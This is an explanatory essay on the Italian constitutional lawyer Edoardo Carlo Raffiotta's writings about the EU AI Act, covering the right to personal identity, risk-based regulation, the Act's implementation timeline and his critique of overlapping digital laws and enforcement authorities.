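# Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta on the EU AI Act and constitutional principles

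## Raffiotta's writings and the law they discuss

Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta is an Italian professor of constitutional law at the University of Milan-Bicocca who writes on digital technology and constitutional rights. Since 2022 he has written about the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Raffiotta welcomes the Act's risk-based approach, which sets duties according to how dangerous a use of AI is, because he thinks only adaptable rules can keep up with the technology. He also thinks the EU has passed too many overlapping digital laws, including the AI Act.

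### Career

Raffiotta took his law degree at Catania in 2004 and his doctorate in constitutional law at Bologna in 2008. He taught at Bologna from 2011 to 2021, according to his Legal 500 directory profile, *Edoardo Raffiotta*. Since 2022 he has been "of counsel", a senior lawyer who is not a partner, at the law firm LCA Studio Legale. The firm's page, *Edoardo Raffiotta*, lists his fields as data protection, administrative law, technology and artificial intelligence.

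He has also worked for the Italian state. From March 2021 to October 2023 he was legal adviser to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. A prime ministerial decree of 13 October 2023 then appointed him to a thirteen-member committee to update Italy's national AI strategies, in support of Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation. When Raffiotta complained in 2023 that too many authorities enforce too many digital laws, he was advising one of those authorities and working for a firm that advises on such laws. He therefore knew the problem first-hand but was not a detached observer of it.

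### Five works and their dates

Five of Raffiotta's works are relevant to this subject. The AI Act changed considerably between proposal and adoption, so the date of each text matters.

- **March 2022.** Raffiotta and Massimiliano Baroni published *Intelligenza artificiale, strumenti di identificazione e tutela dell'identità* (2022) online on 10 March, ahead of its appearance in the *BioLaw Journal*. They argue that AI forces lawyers to rethink identity and identification, because identification now relies on data and the analysis of big data can reveal a person's digital identity. Raffiotta and Baroni picture EU protection as an equilateral triangle of cybersecurity, data protection and AI regulation. The AI Act was then a Commission proposal less than a year old.
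- **2022.** With Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and Carmelo Fontana he edited *AI Anthology*, a collection on the legal, economic and social sides of AI. It includes chapters on cybersecurity and on gender discrimination. The Act was still under negotiation.
- **Late 2022.** In *Cybersecurity regulation in the European Union and the issues of constitutional law* (2022), Raffiotta treats cyber-attacks as a threat to the constitutional rights of citizens and businesses, and increasingly to the political stability of states. He also warns against excessive intervention by public authorities in business. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, agreed its position on the AI Act that December.
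- **2023.** His article on over-regulation, his name for the build-up of digital laws and enforcers, is *Dalla self-regulation alla over-regulation in ambito digitale* (2023). It came out in the year's second issue of the journal *Osservatorio sulle fonti*. Parliament voted its own amendments to the Act in June 2023, and the two institutions reached a deal only in December.
- **2024.** His chapter on the person and identity, between AI and the metaverse, appeared in *Automatisierung von juristischen Entscheidungen* (2024), a volume that Iole Fargnoli edited after a colloquium in Bern. By then the Act was law.

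Raffiotta seems to have written much of the 2024 chapter in Fargnoli's volume in 2023 and partly updated it the following summer. He spoke on the metaverse at a conference in Messina in July 2023, and the chapter still describes the Data Act, an EU law on access to data adopted in December 2023, as a proposal. But a later footnote cites the AI Act by its final number and gives its publication date as 12 July 2024.

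Four of the five works came out before the AI Act was adopted, and the fifth discusses the adopted text only in one sentence and its footnote, on transparency duties and impact assessment. Nearly all of the writing therefore concerns the proposal. All five works also predate Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on artificial intelligence.

The gap in time affects how far Raffiotta's views apply to the final text. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it did not require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The legislature added both during the negotiations. Raffiotta's praise for the Act's method still applies because the method survived, but his views on particular provisions need more care.

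### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, which the European Commission sets out on its page about the law.

The top tier covers uses that the EU regards as a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods or rights, and these are illegal. One example is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treats them worse in ways that are unjustified or unrelated to the original behaviour.

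The next tier, high-risk systems, is lawful but subject to strict duties. A system can fall into this tier because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by existing EU safety law, such as a lift or a toy. It can also do so because it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment, credit, policing, migration and justice. The list includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs.

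The third tier carries disclosure duties. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, falls into the lowest tier, for which the Act adds no specific duties. According to the Commission, this tier contains the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU.

General-purpose models have their own rules because a model with thousands of uses can't be assigned to a tier by its use. All providers of these models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with chemical weapons or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

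Most duties fall on two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work. If a software house sells a CV-sorting program to a bank, the software house is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Before the sale, the software house must:

- assess and reduce the risks
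- use training data good enough to limit discriminatory results
- make the program log its activity
- write the technical documentation and instructions
- design the program so that people can oversee it
- reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The bank must then assign people to oversee the program and monitor how it performs. Both must report serious incidents. The Act aims to protect the job applicant but gives her few direct rights. She can complain to an authority and, in some cases, ask the bank to explain a decision. For most other claims, she must rely on older laws on data protection and discrimination.

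This design follows from the Act's legal basis. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and its main source of power for the Act is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets it harmonise national laws so that goods and services can circulate in a single market. Andrea Simoncini, a constitutional lawyer at Florence, emphasises this basis in *AI Act e digital constitutionalism* (2025), and reads the Act as industrial and market legislation, a deliberate compromise between promoting trade and protecting rights.

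The other basis is Article 16 TFEU, on the protection of personal data. It supports only the few provisions that restrict how law enforcement may use AI to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, sort them by such traits, or predict whether they will offend. This is a smaller role for the rights basis than the Act's aims might suggest.

### What applies in December 2026

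The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates after the latest amendments.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
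| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by certain systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as recruitment and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the bans, the disclosure duties and the rules for general-purpose models all apply, but the core duties for high-risk systems do not. A bank can use a CV-sorting program that meets none of the Act's requirements on data quality or human oversight, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply to the bank. This is a serious limitation for a constitutional assessment, because the duties not yet in application cover the areas in which AI most directly affects liberty and equality.

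The legislature originally set August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the products. It postponed both in an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes the delay largely to the late arrival of technical standards, the detailed specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. The Omnibus also softened the literacy duty. Organisations once had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they need only support the development of that knowledge. But the Omnibus also added the ninth ban, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the core obligations stayed intact.

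Several bodies share enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, systems that a provider builds on its own model, and AI within the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that effective enforcement will depend on whether member states properly designate and fund their authorities.

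### The constitutional provisions

Raffiotta approaches all this as a constitutional lawyer, and the standards he and his colleagues apply come from both Italian and EU law.

Under Article 2 of the Italian Constitution, the Republic recognises and guarantees the inviolable rights of the person, both as an individual and in the social groups in which personality develops. The article does not list these rights, so Italian courts have been able to recognise some that the drafters of 1947 did not write down. One is the right to personal identity, which protects people against public misrepresentation of their personality and beliefs.

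The first paragraph of Article 3 declares citizens equal before the law, without distinction of sex, race, language, religion, political opinion, or personal and social conditions. Lawyers call this formal equality. A public office would breach this paragraph if it ranked applicants with a program that marked women down for being women. The second paragraph gives the Republic the task of removing the economic and social obstacles that in practice limit people's freedom and equality. This principle, called substantive equality, can justify active measures, such as a duty to test a program for bias before anyone relies on it.

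The EU has its own catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the treaties since 2009. Its rights include human dignity, private life, the protection of personal data, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. The Charter binds the EU institutions in everything they do, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled an entire directive on the retention of phone and internet records because it interfered too far with privacy and data protection. The court could annul a provision of the AI Act on the same grounds.

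When a directly applicable EU rule conflicts with a national one, the EU rule prevails. The Court of Justice established this principle, known as the primacy of EU law, in *Costa v ENEL* in 1964. Italy's Constitutional Court accepts primacy under Article 11 of the Constitution, which permits limits on sovereignty, but it does not allow EU law to override the supreme principles of the Italian constitutional order or the inviolable rights of the person. Italian lawyers call these protected areas *controlimiti*, or counter-limits. In theory they apply to the AI Act too, though the Court would invoke them only in an extreme conflict.

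Ordinary statutes have no such protection. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in Italy without an Italian law to implement it, and the Italian Parliament can legislate only where the Act leaves room. Law 132/2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, was published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official journal, on 25 September 2025. Its first article commits the country to a correct, transparent and responsible use of AI with human beings at its centre, and requires that the law be interpreted and applied in conformity with the AI Act. If a provision of the Italian law still contradicted a directly applicable rule of the Act, an Italian judge would have to refuse to apply that provision.

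## Risk-based rules and the right to personal identity

Raffiotta uses the right to personal identity to defend the AI Act's risk-based method. Italian law has distinguished identity (who a person is) from identification (working out who someone is from a sign such as a name or a face). In his view, AI erodes that distinction, so rules tied to fixed legal categories will fail and the law needs rules that can adapt.

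### From a referendum poster to Article 2

The right to personal identity is about half a century old, and Raffiotta (2010) traced its history in *Appunti in materia di diritto all'identità personale*. In the spring of 1974, Italians were about to vote on repealing their divorce law. The committee for repeal put up a poster with a photograph of a man and a woman who both supported divorce. They had agreed to the photograph's publication years earlier, for a photography competition.

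On 6 May the Pretura di Roma, a lower court, found that the committee had misused the couple's image, which Article 10 of the civil code protects. It also found that the committee had presented them as holding a political view opposite to their own. The judge called this a violation of the right to personal identity and ordered newspapers to publish a correction.

No statute mentioned such a right, and in 1971 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for ordinary civil and criminal cases, had denied that people could always demand respect for the historical truth about themselves. Lower courts immediately disagreed with one another. The Communist Party complained that the same committee had trimmed quotations from its late leader Palmiro Togliatti so that the party seemed to oppose divorce. The Rome court upheld the complaint on 7 May. Three days later a court in Pontedera rejected an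 identical one, reasoning that the law protects only the rights it lists and that the committee was exercising its freedom of expression under Article 21 of the Constitution.

The Veronesi case settled the matter. A journalist had asked the oncologist Umberto Veronesi whether harmless cigarettes existed. Veronesi answered that some did less harm than others, but that everything would be simpler if people were persuaded not to smoke. A tobacco company then advertised its light cigarettes by claiming that, according to Veronesi, this type cut the risk of cancer almost by half. Two Milan courts ruled in Veronesi's favor by extending the right to one's name.

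The Court of Cassation agreed with the result in judgment 3769 of 1985 but gave the right a basis of its own. It reasoned that a name or a face identifies a person physically and legally, while identity covers the whole person, including intellectual, political, religious and professional life. The court also distinguished the right to privacy, which keeps private facts out of circulation, from the right to identity, which requires that whatever circulates be true. It read Article 2 as an open clause that can include new rights. By analogy with the right to a name, a victim can ask a judge to stop the misrepresentation, award damages and order publication of the judgment.

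The Constitutional Court confirmed the right, which it described as a "right to be oneself", in judgment 13 of 1994. The case concerned a man who stood to lose his surname after forty years because his birth certificate was partly false. Some constitutional lawyers had objected to the courts' development of the right. Paolo Barile thought Article 2 protected only the rights that the Constitution names. Alessandro Pace feared for freedom of the press, since the Constitution forbids some falsehoods but grants nobody a general right to the truth. Raffiotta sided with the courts, though he thought the Constitutional Court had perhaps extended the right too far in later cases on surnames and parentage.

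### What AI does to the distinction

In 2010 Raffiotta expected little from internet legislation. He thought ways of protecting identity would have to develop within the internet itself, because courts could act only after the damage was done and regulating the internet seemed a contradiction in terms. The 2022 essay shows much more trust in preventive law.

Raffiotta and Baroni explain why the old distinction between identification and identity no longer holds. Identifying people once took a name or a picture, but now the traces they leave online can be enough, starting with the IP address of their device. Identity has changed even more. By collecting and interpreting what people do online, algorithms can infer their sexual orientation, religious belief or political opinion. These traits used to form a single personality that outsiders knew only in part, but now a company can separate them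 and read each one as it would an address. Lawyers can no longer say with confidence whether a piece of data belongs to identification or to identity, so rules that depend on the distinction become hard to apply.

The essay concludes that the risk-based approach deserves full support because only "adaptive" regulation can withstand this strain on legal definitions. According to a note on its first page, Raffiotta wrote the parts on identity and the two case studies, and Baroni wrote the parts on EU law, including this endorsement. Raffiotta then adopted the endorsement in nearly the same words in a footnote to his chapter in Fargnoli's volume, so he shares the view, but he has never defended it at length.

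Baroni also drafted the image of the equilateral triangle. One side is cybersecurity, covered by the EU's directive on network security and its 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The second is data protection, covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which guards against identity theft and encourages companies to make data anonymous. Data are safe only on secure systems. The third side is the AI proposal, which added rules for identifying people at a distance by physical traits such as their faces or the way they walk. The sides are equal because, on this view, if one fails, the others fail too.

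### TikTok and the police cameras

In both case studies the Garante applied data protection law. Raffiotta was advising the Garante when the essay came out, which may have influenced his approval of its decisions.

The first concerns TikTok. In January 2021 a ten-year-old girl in Palermo suffocated, apparently while imitating a "challenge" popular on the platform. The Garante had already objected in December to how TikTok checked ages. On 22 January it issued an urgent order forbidding the company to use the data of any user whose age it had not established with certainty. In Italy children under 14 cannot consent to such use on their own. The Garante relied on the child's best interests, which are a primary consideration under Article 24 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also relied on the GDPR's call for special protection of children and on the GDPR duty to build data protection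 into a service's design. Under that duty TikTok could not excuse itself by saying that a child had lied about her age.

TikTok promised to keep out children under 13, mainly by using AI to estimate ages. Raffiotta and Baroni accept that AI is practically indispensable with so many users, but they ask whether a less intrusive method could work alongside it. One proposal is for an adult to vouch for the child with a digital identity or a payment card. They also criticise the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the authority of the country where a company is based, here Ireland, takes the lead. They call for real cooperation between national authorities. The case illustrates the blurring because the company has to learn more about all its users in order to protect children.

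The other case concerns SARI, a facial recognition system for the Italian police. In 2018 the Garante approved a version that compares a suspect's picture with a database, because the software only assists an officer, who checks each result. In March 2021 it rejected SARI Real-Time, which would scan the faces of passers-by live in public places. The system would process data automatically on a large scale, including data about people at political demonstrations, and so reveal their opinions. Such a strong interference with private life needed a legal basis, and the Garante found none. Later that year Parliament suspended facial recognition cameras in public places, with an exception for crime prevention.

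Raffiotta concludes that the same technology can help or harm, and that lawyers must weigh each use separately. He adds that faces no longer serve only to identify people. Software that reads expressions purportedly detects moods and even political ideas, which are part of a person's identity.

The SARI decisions support regulation by use, since the Garante gave opposite answers on two uses of one technology. They offer less support for risk tiers, because the Garante reached both answers by applying general principles, years before the AI Act, and rejected SARI Real-Time because it lacked a legal basis.

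### A fake Tom Hanks

Raffiotta opens his chapter in Fargnoli's volume with an advertisement that used AI to reproduce the actor Tom Hanks's face and voice without his consent. Raffiotta says it promoted a toothpaste. He calls it a textbook violation of the right to personal identity that goes beyond the classic cases, because the technology makes people appear to express thoughts they never had.

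The right to identity would serve Hanks best. His position resembles Veronesi's, since a company has attributed to him an endorsement he never gave. He would not have to show that the advertisement insulted him or damaged his reputation. A judge could stop the campaign, award damages and have the judgment published. If Hanks had in fact recommended that toothpaste, his identity claim would be weaker, but he could still sue over the use of his image. In either case he must find the advertiser and go to court, and by then millions of people may have seen the video.

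Data protection law offers a cheaper route. A recognisable face and voice are personal data, so the advertiser needs a lawful ground to use them, and it has none. Hanks could demand deletion, or complain to the Garante, which can prohibit the use and impose a fine. Raffiotta values the GDPR's rights to correct and remove information because people change and their public identity has to change with them. But he calls the tools for limiting the circulation of material after it is published chronically inadequate, and gives the spread of intimate images without consent as the clearest example.

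The AI Act would give Hanks the least help. Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, an advertiser that uses a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered the content, and the company that supplies the software must make its output detectable as artificial. These duties protect the audience. Hanks could report a missing label to an authority, but Article 50 gives him no right to removal or compensation, and a correctly labelled fake would comply with the article. The label might not correct the misrepresentation either, because actors can license their likeness, and a viewer who reads "made with AI" may still assume that Hanks agreed. The Act's new ban on systems that produce sexual deepfakes doesn't cover a toothpaste commercial.

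Raffiotta mentions the Act's transparency duties only briefly and doesn't compare them with the older remedies. The comparison supports his idea that the laws work together, but the three laws give this victim very unequal protection. A right that judges developed from one sentence of the Constitution protects him better than the newest and most detailed of the three laws.

The chapter also discusses virtual worlds, where someone might build an avatar in another person's likeness, or one that keeps talking after its owner has died. Raffiotta doesn't rely on legislation alone, and writes that the first article of an ideal constitution for such worlds would be awareness, culture and knowledge.

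### Equality and bias

Equality gets much less attention in these texts. Raffiotta and Baroni worry that machines will infer sensitive traits. They cite Council of Europe guidelines against using facial recognition solely to determine someone's skin colour, beliefs, sex, ethnic origin or health, and note that the AI proposal defined "biometric categorisation", the sorting of people by such traits. But they don't discuss systems that misidentify some groups more often than others, or profiles that disadvantage a group. In the 2024 chapter, Raffiotta refers readers to Marilisa D'Amico and Costanza Nardocci, who wrote on AI and gender discrimination in the anthology he co-edited.

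This is a gap because the right to identity cannot replace the right to equality. It protects people against falsehood, but discrimination often relies on accurate information. A program that correctly infers an applicant's religion and lowers her score for it discriminates against her without misrepresenting her. A score kept in a company's files is also very different from a poster displayed in public.

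The AI Act deals with discrimination more directly. It bans biometric categorisation that infers race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires providers to use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, to examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take measures against any they find. Substantive equality can justify active measures of this kind. For example, a company that trained a CV-sorting program on twenty years of its own mostly male hires would have to look for the resulting skew before selling the program.

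Article 27 also requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The assessment must set out whom the system will affect, what harm it could do to them, how people will supervise it and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank would therefore have to assess its credit-scoring program but not its CV-sorting program, even though both can discriminate. Neither duty applies until December 2027.

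Attilio Luigi Maria Toscano, a constitutional lawyer at Catania, doubts that the assessment will achieve much. In *Oltre il risk-based approach, verso un “costituzionalismo algoritmico sostanziale” nell’era dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2025), he calls it closer to a bureaucratic formality than to independent control. He writes that the provider drafts it, whereas Article 27 gives the task to the deployer. His objection still holds, because the deployer is judging its own plan to use the system.

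### Does grading by risk weaken rights?

Toscano's broader objection is to risk-based regulation itself, and he names Raffiotta and Baroni as holding the opposite view. An inviolable right, he argues, is a limit that no power may cross. Once a legislature treats interference with that right as a risk, companies and authorities will measure it, reduce it and accept what remains. They will ask how much risk of violating human dignity is tolerable instead of whether a system violates it. His best evidence is the ban on manipulative AI, which applies only if the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Toscano infers that manipulation below that threshold is lawful, at least under the Act. He wants the law to require developers to build dignity and substantive equality into a system from the start.

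The criticism is especially awkward for Raffiotta. Italian courts developed the right to identity for people who could not show the usual kinds of harm, and the couple on the poster won because it misrepresented them. A threshold of significant harm would exclude many such claims.

Still, Toscano overstates the contrast. Constitutional rights were balanced against other interests long before anyone graded AI by risk, and Pace objected to the right to identity because it had to be weighed against free speech. Toscano answers that the core of a right must stay out of the balance, especially against purely economic interests, but the Act's outright bans can be read as an attempt to keep it out. The Act also doesn't replace other law, so a system that meets every high-risk requirement can still breach the GDPR or the right to identity. The danger he describes is greatest where the Act is a person's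 only protection, as it may be for someone a system has subtly manipulated.

Oreste Pollicino, who teaches constitutional law at Bocconi University in Milan, describes the same shift with less alarm. Pollicino (2025), in *Possiamo affermare che l’AI Act sia parte integrante del digital constitutionalism?*, sees a move from weighing values against each other to managing risk, and calls risk the new constitutional metric. He doesn't think Europe has given up its principles, because the Act translates them into tools that can adapt as the technology changes, and its bans set a fixed limit to protect dignity. This is close to Raffiotta's position. Pollicino sees remedies as the weak point, since it remains uncertain how far individuals can challenge automated decisions in court. Without such remedies, the guarantees may have little effect in practice, a concern the Hanks example supports.

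### Adaptable tiers or adaptable rules

Another criticism concerns a step that Raffiotta doesn't defend, from "rules must adapt" to "risk tiers are right". Claudio Novelli, a legal philosopher at Bologna, studied the drafts shortly before adoption. Novelli (2024), in *L’Artificial Intelligence Act Europeo*, objects that the legislature fixed risk levels in advance, mostly by field of use, instead of assessing concrete situations. As a result, heavy duties apply to some harmless systems, such as software that organises teaching materials, but not to some dangerous ones, such as AI in video games that encourages addiction or steers children towards purchases. The 2022 essay had praised a flexible, case-by-case approach, which Novelli argues the Act doesn't take.

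The final text partly accommodates his position. A provider can show that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Novelli also concedes that fixed levels are simpler and cheaper to apply and let companies predict their costs. Toscano cites a similar judgement by the constitutional lawyer Filippo Donati, who in *La protezione dei diritti fondamentali nel Regolamento sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2025) broadly accepts the risk-based approach but warns that predefined categories may prove inadequate or soon become obsolete.

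The Act's adaptability depends largely on Article 7, which lets the European Commission amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within a field already listed and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already there. It could add a new kind of recruitment software, because employment is a listed field, but it could not add Novelli's video games merely because they are games, since gaming is not listed. New fields and new bans need ordinary legislation, such as the amending law that banned systems that produce sexual deepfakes.

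So the Act adapts easily within its categories but slowly at their boundaries, where Raffiotta expects problems. Tiers do not in themselves make a law adaptable. A legislature could let the Commission revise a single list of duties every year, or make four tiers almost impossible to change. In Raffiotta's examples, the rules that adapted best had no tiers. Article 2 has covered a referendum poster and a cigarette advertisement, and he extends it to a deepfake. The general principles of data protection law were enough to deal with TikTok and SARI.

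His argument therefore makes a good case for open standards and for lists that are easy to amend. Tiers need a separate defence, and Novelli argues that they set clear priorities and put the heaviest duties where the danger to fundamental values is greatest. This argument from proportionality holds only to the extent that the legislature has sorted uses of AI correctly.

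## Overlapping EU laws and democratic accountability

Raffiotta supports adaptable rules, but he thinks the EU now has too many digital laws and authorities for anyone to apply the laws consistently. He argued this in the 2023 article on over-regulation and again in *Shaping Europe’s Digital Future Through a Change of Perspective* (2025), which was published after the five works listed earlier. The 2025 work also examines the adopted AI Act in detail and mentions Law 132/2025.

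### The over-regulation thesis

The 2023 article begins with the growth of EU rules on cybersecurity, privacy, AI and digital services. In its abstract, Raffiotta predicts that the AI Act will be hard to coordinate with two groups of laws. The first governs data and its security, and includes the GDPR, the Data Act and the NIS directives on network security. The second governs online companies, and includes the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and the duties of platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the most dominant platforms. Member states also add their own laws. Raffiotta's example is Italy's National Cyber Security Perimeter, a 2019 scheme for organisations that perform essential state functions. Italy set it up alongside the EU rules and issued five further decrees to run it.

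In its discussion of public law, the 2025 text explains that a company can't work out in advance what it must do if several laws cover the same process and none ranks above the others. Its duties then depend on what it later negotiates with the authorities. Raffiotta cites Giovanna De Minico, who noted in 2011 that a multitude of internet rules raises the question of which should apply first. He also argues from Article 52 of the EU Charter, which allows only necessary and proportionate limits on rights. Five duties might each pass that test alone but together burden the same company excessively, and a court that reviews one law at a time may never assess their combined effect.

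Raffiotta warns in his 2023 abstract that overlapping laws could make European companies less competitive. In his 2025 article, he adds that compliance can cost small and medium-sized firms up to 12% of revenue, against 5% in the United States, and that 40 of 141 European "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, have moved abroad since 2008. The relocation figure is weak evidence, because the count starts ten years before the GDPR took effect and companies also move to find investors. Raffiotta also cites a survey of 1,048 data protection professionals by the campaign group noyb, which blames poor compliance with the GDPR partly on weak and uneven enforcement. This suggests that too little enforcement is as much a problem as too many rules. He argues more convincingly that small companies can't absorb compliance costs as large ones can, so laws meant to restrain the largest platforms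 may protect them from competitors.

One of the article's headings calls over-regulation a "strange" attempt by the EU to acquire a role in technology. According to the 2025 text, American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. With few leading developers, the EU exerts influence mainly by setting rules that foreign companies adopt to sell there, which is known as the Brussels effect. Seeking a role in technology is a plausible motive for regulation, but it doesn't explain every rule. For example, the EU added the ban on sexual deepfake systems in 2026 because people were using them to abuse women and children.

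In the last heading, Raffiotta states that a trustworthy digital system needs more than regulation. His other remedy is education. In his chapter in Fargnoli's volume, he argues that future users need instruction so that the internet generation's ease with technology doesn't turn into overconfidence. By 2025 he was proposing an EU-wide programme of short certified courses for workplaces and public offices, meant to deliver results within two or three years. Only 56% of people in the EU had basic digital skills in 2023, against a target of 80% for 2030. Such courses could help people recognise a deepfake, but they would do much less for someone whose loan application a program has rejected, because that person never sees the program.

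### Security, business and overreach

Raffiotta had expressed concern for business before the 2023 article. His 2022 article on cybersecurity called for renewed attention to the balance between security and constitutional freedom, because public authorities intervene too much in companies' activities. Under the Italian Perimeter, the state regulates how the organisations covered buy certain IT supplies and has a say in whether equipment is safe enough. These rules are easy to justify for a power grid, but they still limit a company's choices, and both Article 41 of the Italian Constitution and Article 16 of the Charter protect economic freedom. In 2025 he argued that authorities should weigh this freedom openly against privacy instead of presuming that privacy prevails.

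Raffiotta also accuses the AI Act of overreach, objecting that its computing threshold for systemic risk treats the size of a general-purpose model as a danger, whereas the Act was supposed to regulate uses. He calls the provisions on such models obsolete from the start and wants a system to be able to move to a lower risk tier when new safeguards appear. This considerably qualifies his earlier support, since he still wants adaptive regulation but no longer thinks the Act provides enough of it. His objection to the threshold is less persuasive, because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. The Commission can also change the threshold, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't pose the presumed risk.

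### A bank that scores loan applicants

In his chapter in Fargnoli's volume, Raffiotta says the division of work between authorities is often too intricate. The Garante enforces the GDPR. AGCOM, the communications authority, applies the Digital Services Act, and AGCM, the competition authority, protects consumers and deals with digital markets. For finance, he names the European Central Bank, the Bank of Italy and Consob, which supervises securities markets. He feared in 2024 that the AI Act would add another authority, and Italy has since designated two.

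Suppose an Italian bank buys a program that scores loan applicants. The bank is the deployer and the software house is the provider. These are the main EU-derived rules for the bank:

| Law | The bank's main duties | Main enforcer in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Assign people to oversee the program; assess its effect on fundamental rights | Bank of Italy |
| GDPR | Have a lawful ground for using personal data; limit the data; assess risks; report breaches | Garante |
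| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), on IT security in finance | Manage IT risks; report major incidents | Bank of Italy, with the ECB for the largest banks |
| Consumer credit law | Check whether the applicant can repay | Bank of Italy |
| Consumer protection law | Avoid misleading applicants | AGCM |

The AI Act duties in the table don't apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules for uses including credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

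Fewer authorities are involved than Raffiotta lists. AGCOM has no role unless the bank also runs an online platform, and Consob has none because an ordinary loan is not an investment. For banks, Article 74 of the AI Act gives supervision to the national financial authority, not to the ECB as Raffiotta writes, and requires that authority to pass relevant findings to the ECB. The Bank of Italy therefore enforces three of the five sets of rules, so much of the overlap between laws falls within one institution.

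Some duties under the GDPR and the AI Act overlap. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people, and the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. Both require the bank to describe how it uses the program, what could go wrong for applicants and how it will protect them. The AI Act assessment also covers harm that has little to do with data, such as unequal access to credit. The bank must send the results of the AI Act assessment to the Bank of Italy, but it must consult the Garante about the data protection assessment only if a high risk remains. Raffiotta accepts that the two assessments have different purposes, but asks why a public body should have to register a summary of each.

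Incidents can lead to more duplicate reporting. If a hacker steals applicants' data through the program, the bank must normally notify the Garante within 72 hours. If the incident counts as major under DORA, the bank must also send a first report to its financial supervisor within hours of classifying it. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank may have to report the theft under the AI Act too, if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights. Raffiotta warns of a "notifications overload". The Act reduces this for providers already under equivalent reporting duties. Under the Act, they need to report only incidents that breach fundamental rights law, but a data theft could be one of those.

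Direct conflicts between laws are more serious than repetition. Suppose the bank suspects that the program gives lower scores to applicants from an ethnic minority. To check, it may need to know their ethnic origin, which the GDPR lets organisations use only in narrow circumstances. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which covered the software house but not the bank. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, extends the exception to deployers such as the bank. The bank has no duty to run the test, but it can now use such data if the test is strictly necessary and no other data would work. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Raffiotta had proposed such exemptions for conflicting rules.

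### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the bank rejects an applicant and she complains to both authorities. The Bank of Italy finds that the program meets the AI Act, while the Garante finds that the bank used her data unlawfully. Both can be right, because they apply different laws. Each must give reasons for its decision and defend it in court, but nobody has to answer for the overall result, including contradictory instructions to the bank or a year's delay for the applicant. Raffiotta calls this "polycentric irresponsibility", meaning that several centres hold power and none is clearly accountable for the combined effect of their work.

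He wants fewer authorities, stronger powers for governments, and the Commission as the sole central interpreter of the EU's digital rules. That last role would reduce the influence of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. He also wants companies to be able to challenge the Board's decisions directly before the EU's Court of Justice.

A single interpreter would be easier to hold to account, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission. But Article 8 of the Charter requires an independent authority to control compliance with data protection rules, and the Commission also promotes European industry. Raffiotta asks regulators to follow the Charter more closely, yet doesn't explain how making the Commission the single interpreter would satisfy Article 8. Giving governments more power wouldn't necessarily make the system more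 democratic either. He reasons that governments usually appoint the authorities, but in Italy the two houses of Parliament elect the Garante's four members, so strengthening the government there would weaken elected representatives. Direct access to the Court is easier to support, because it adds a check without moving power to the executive.

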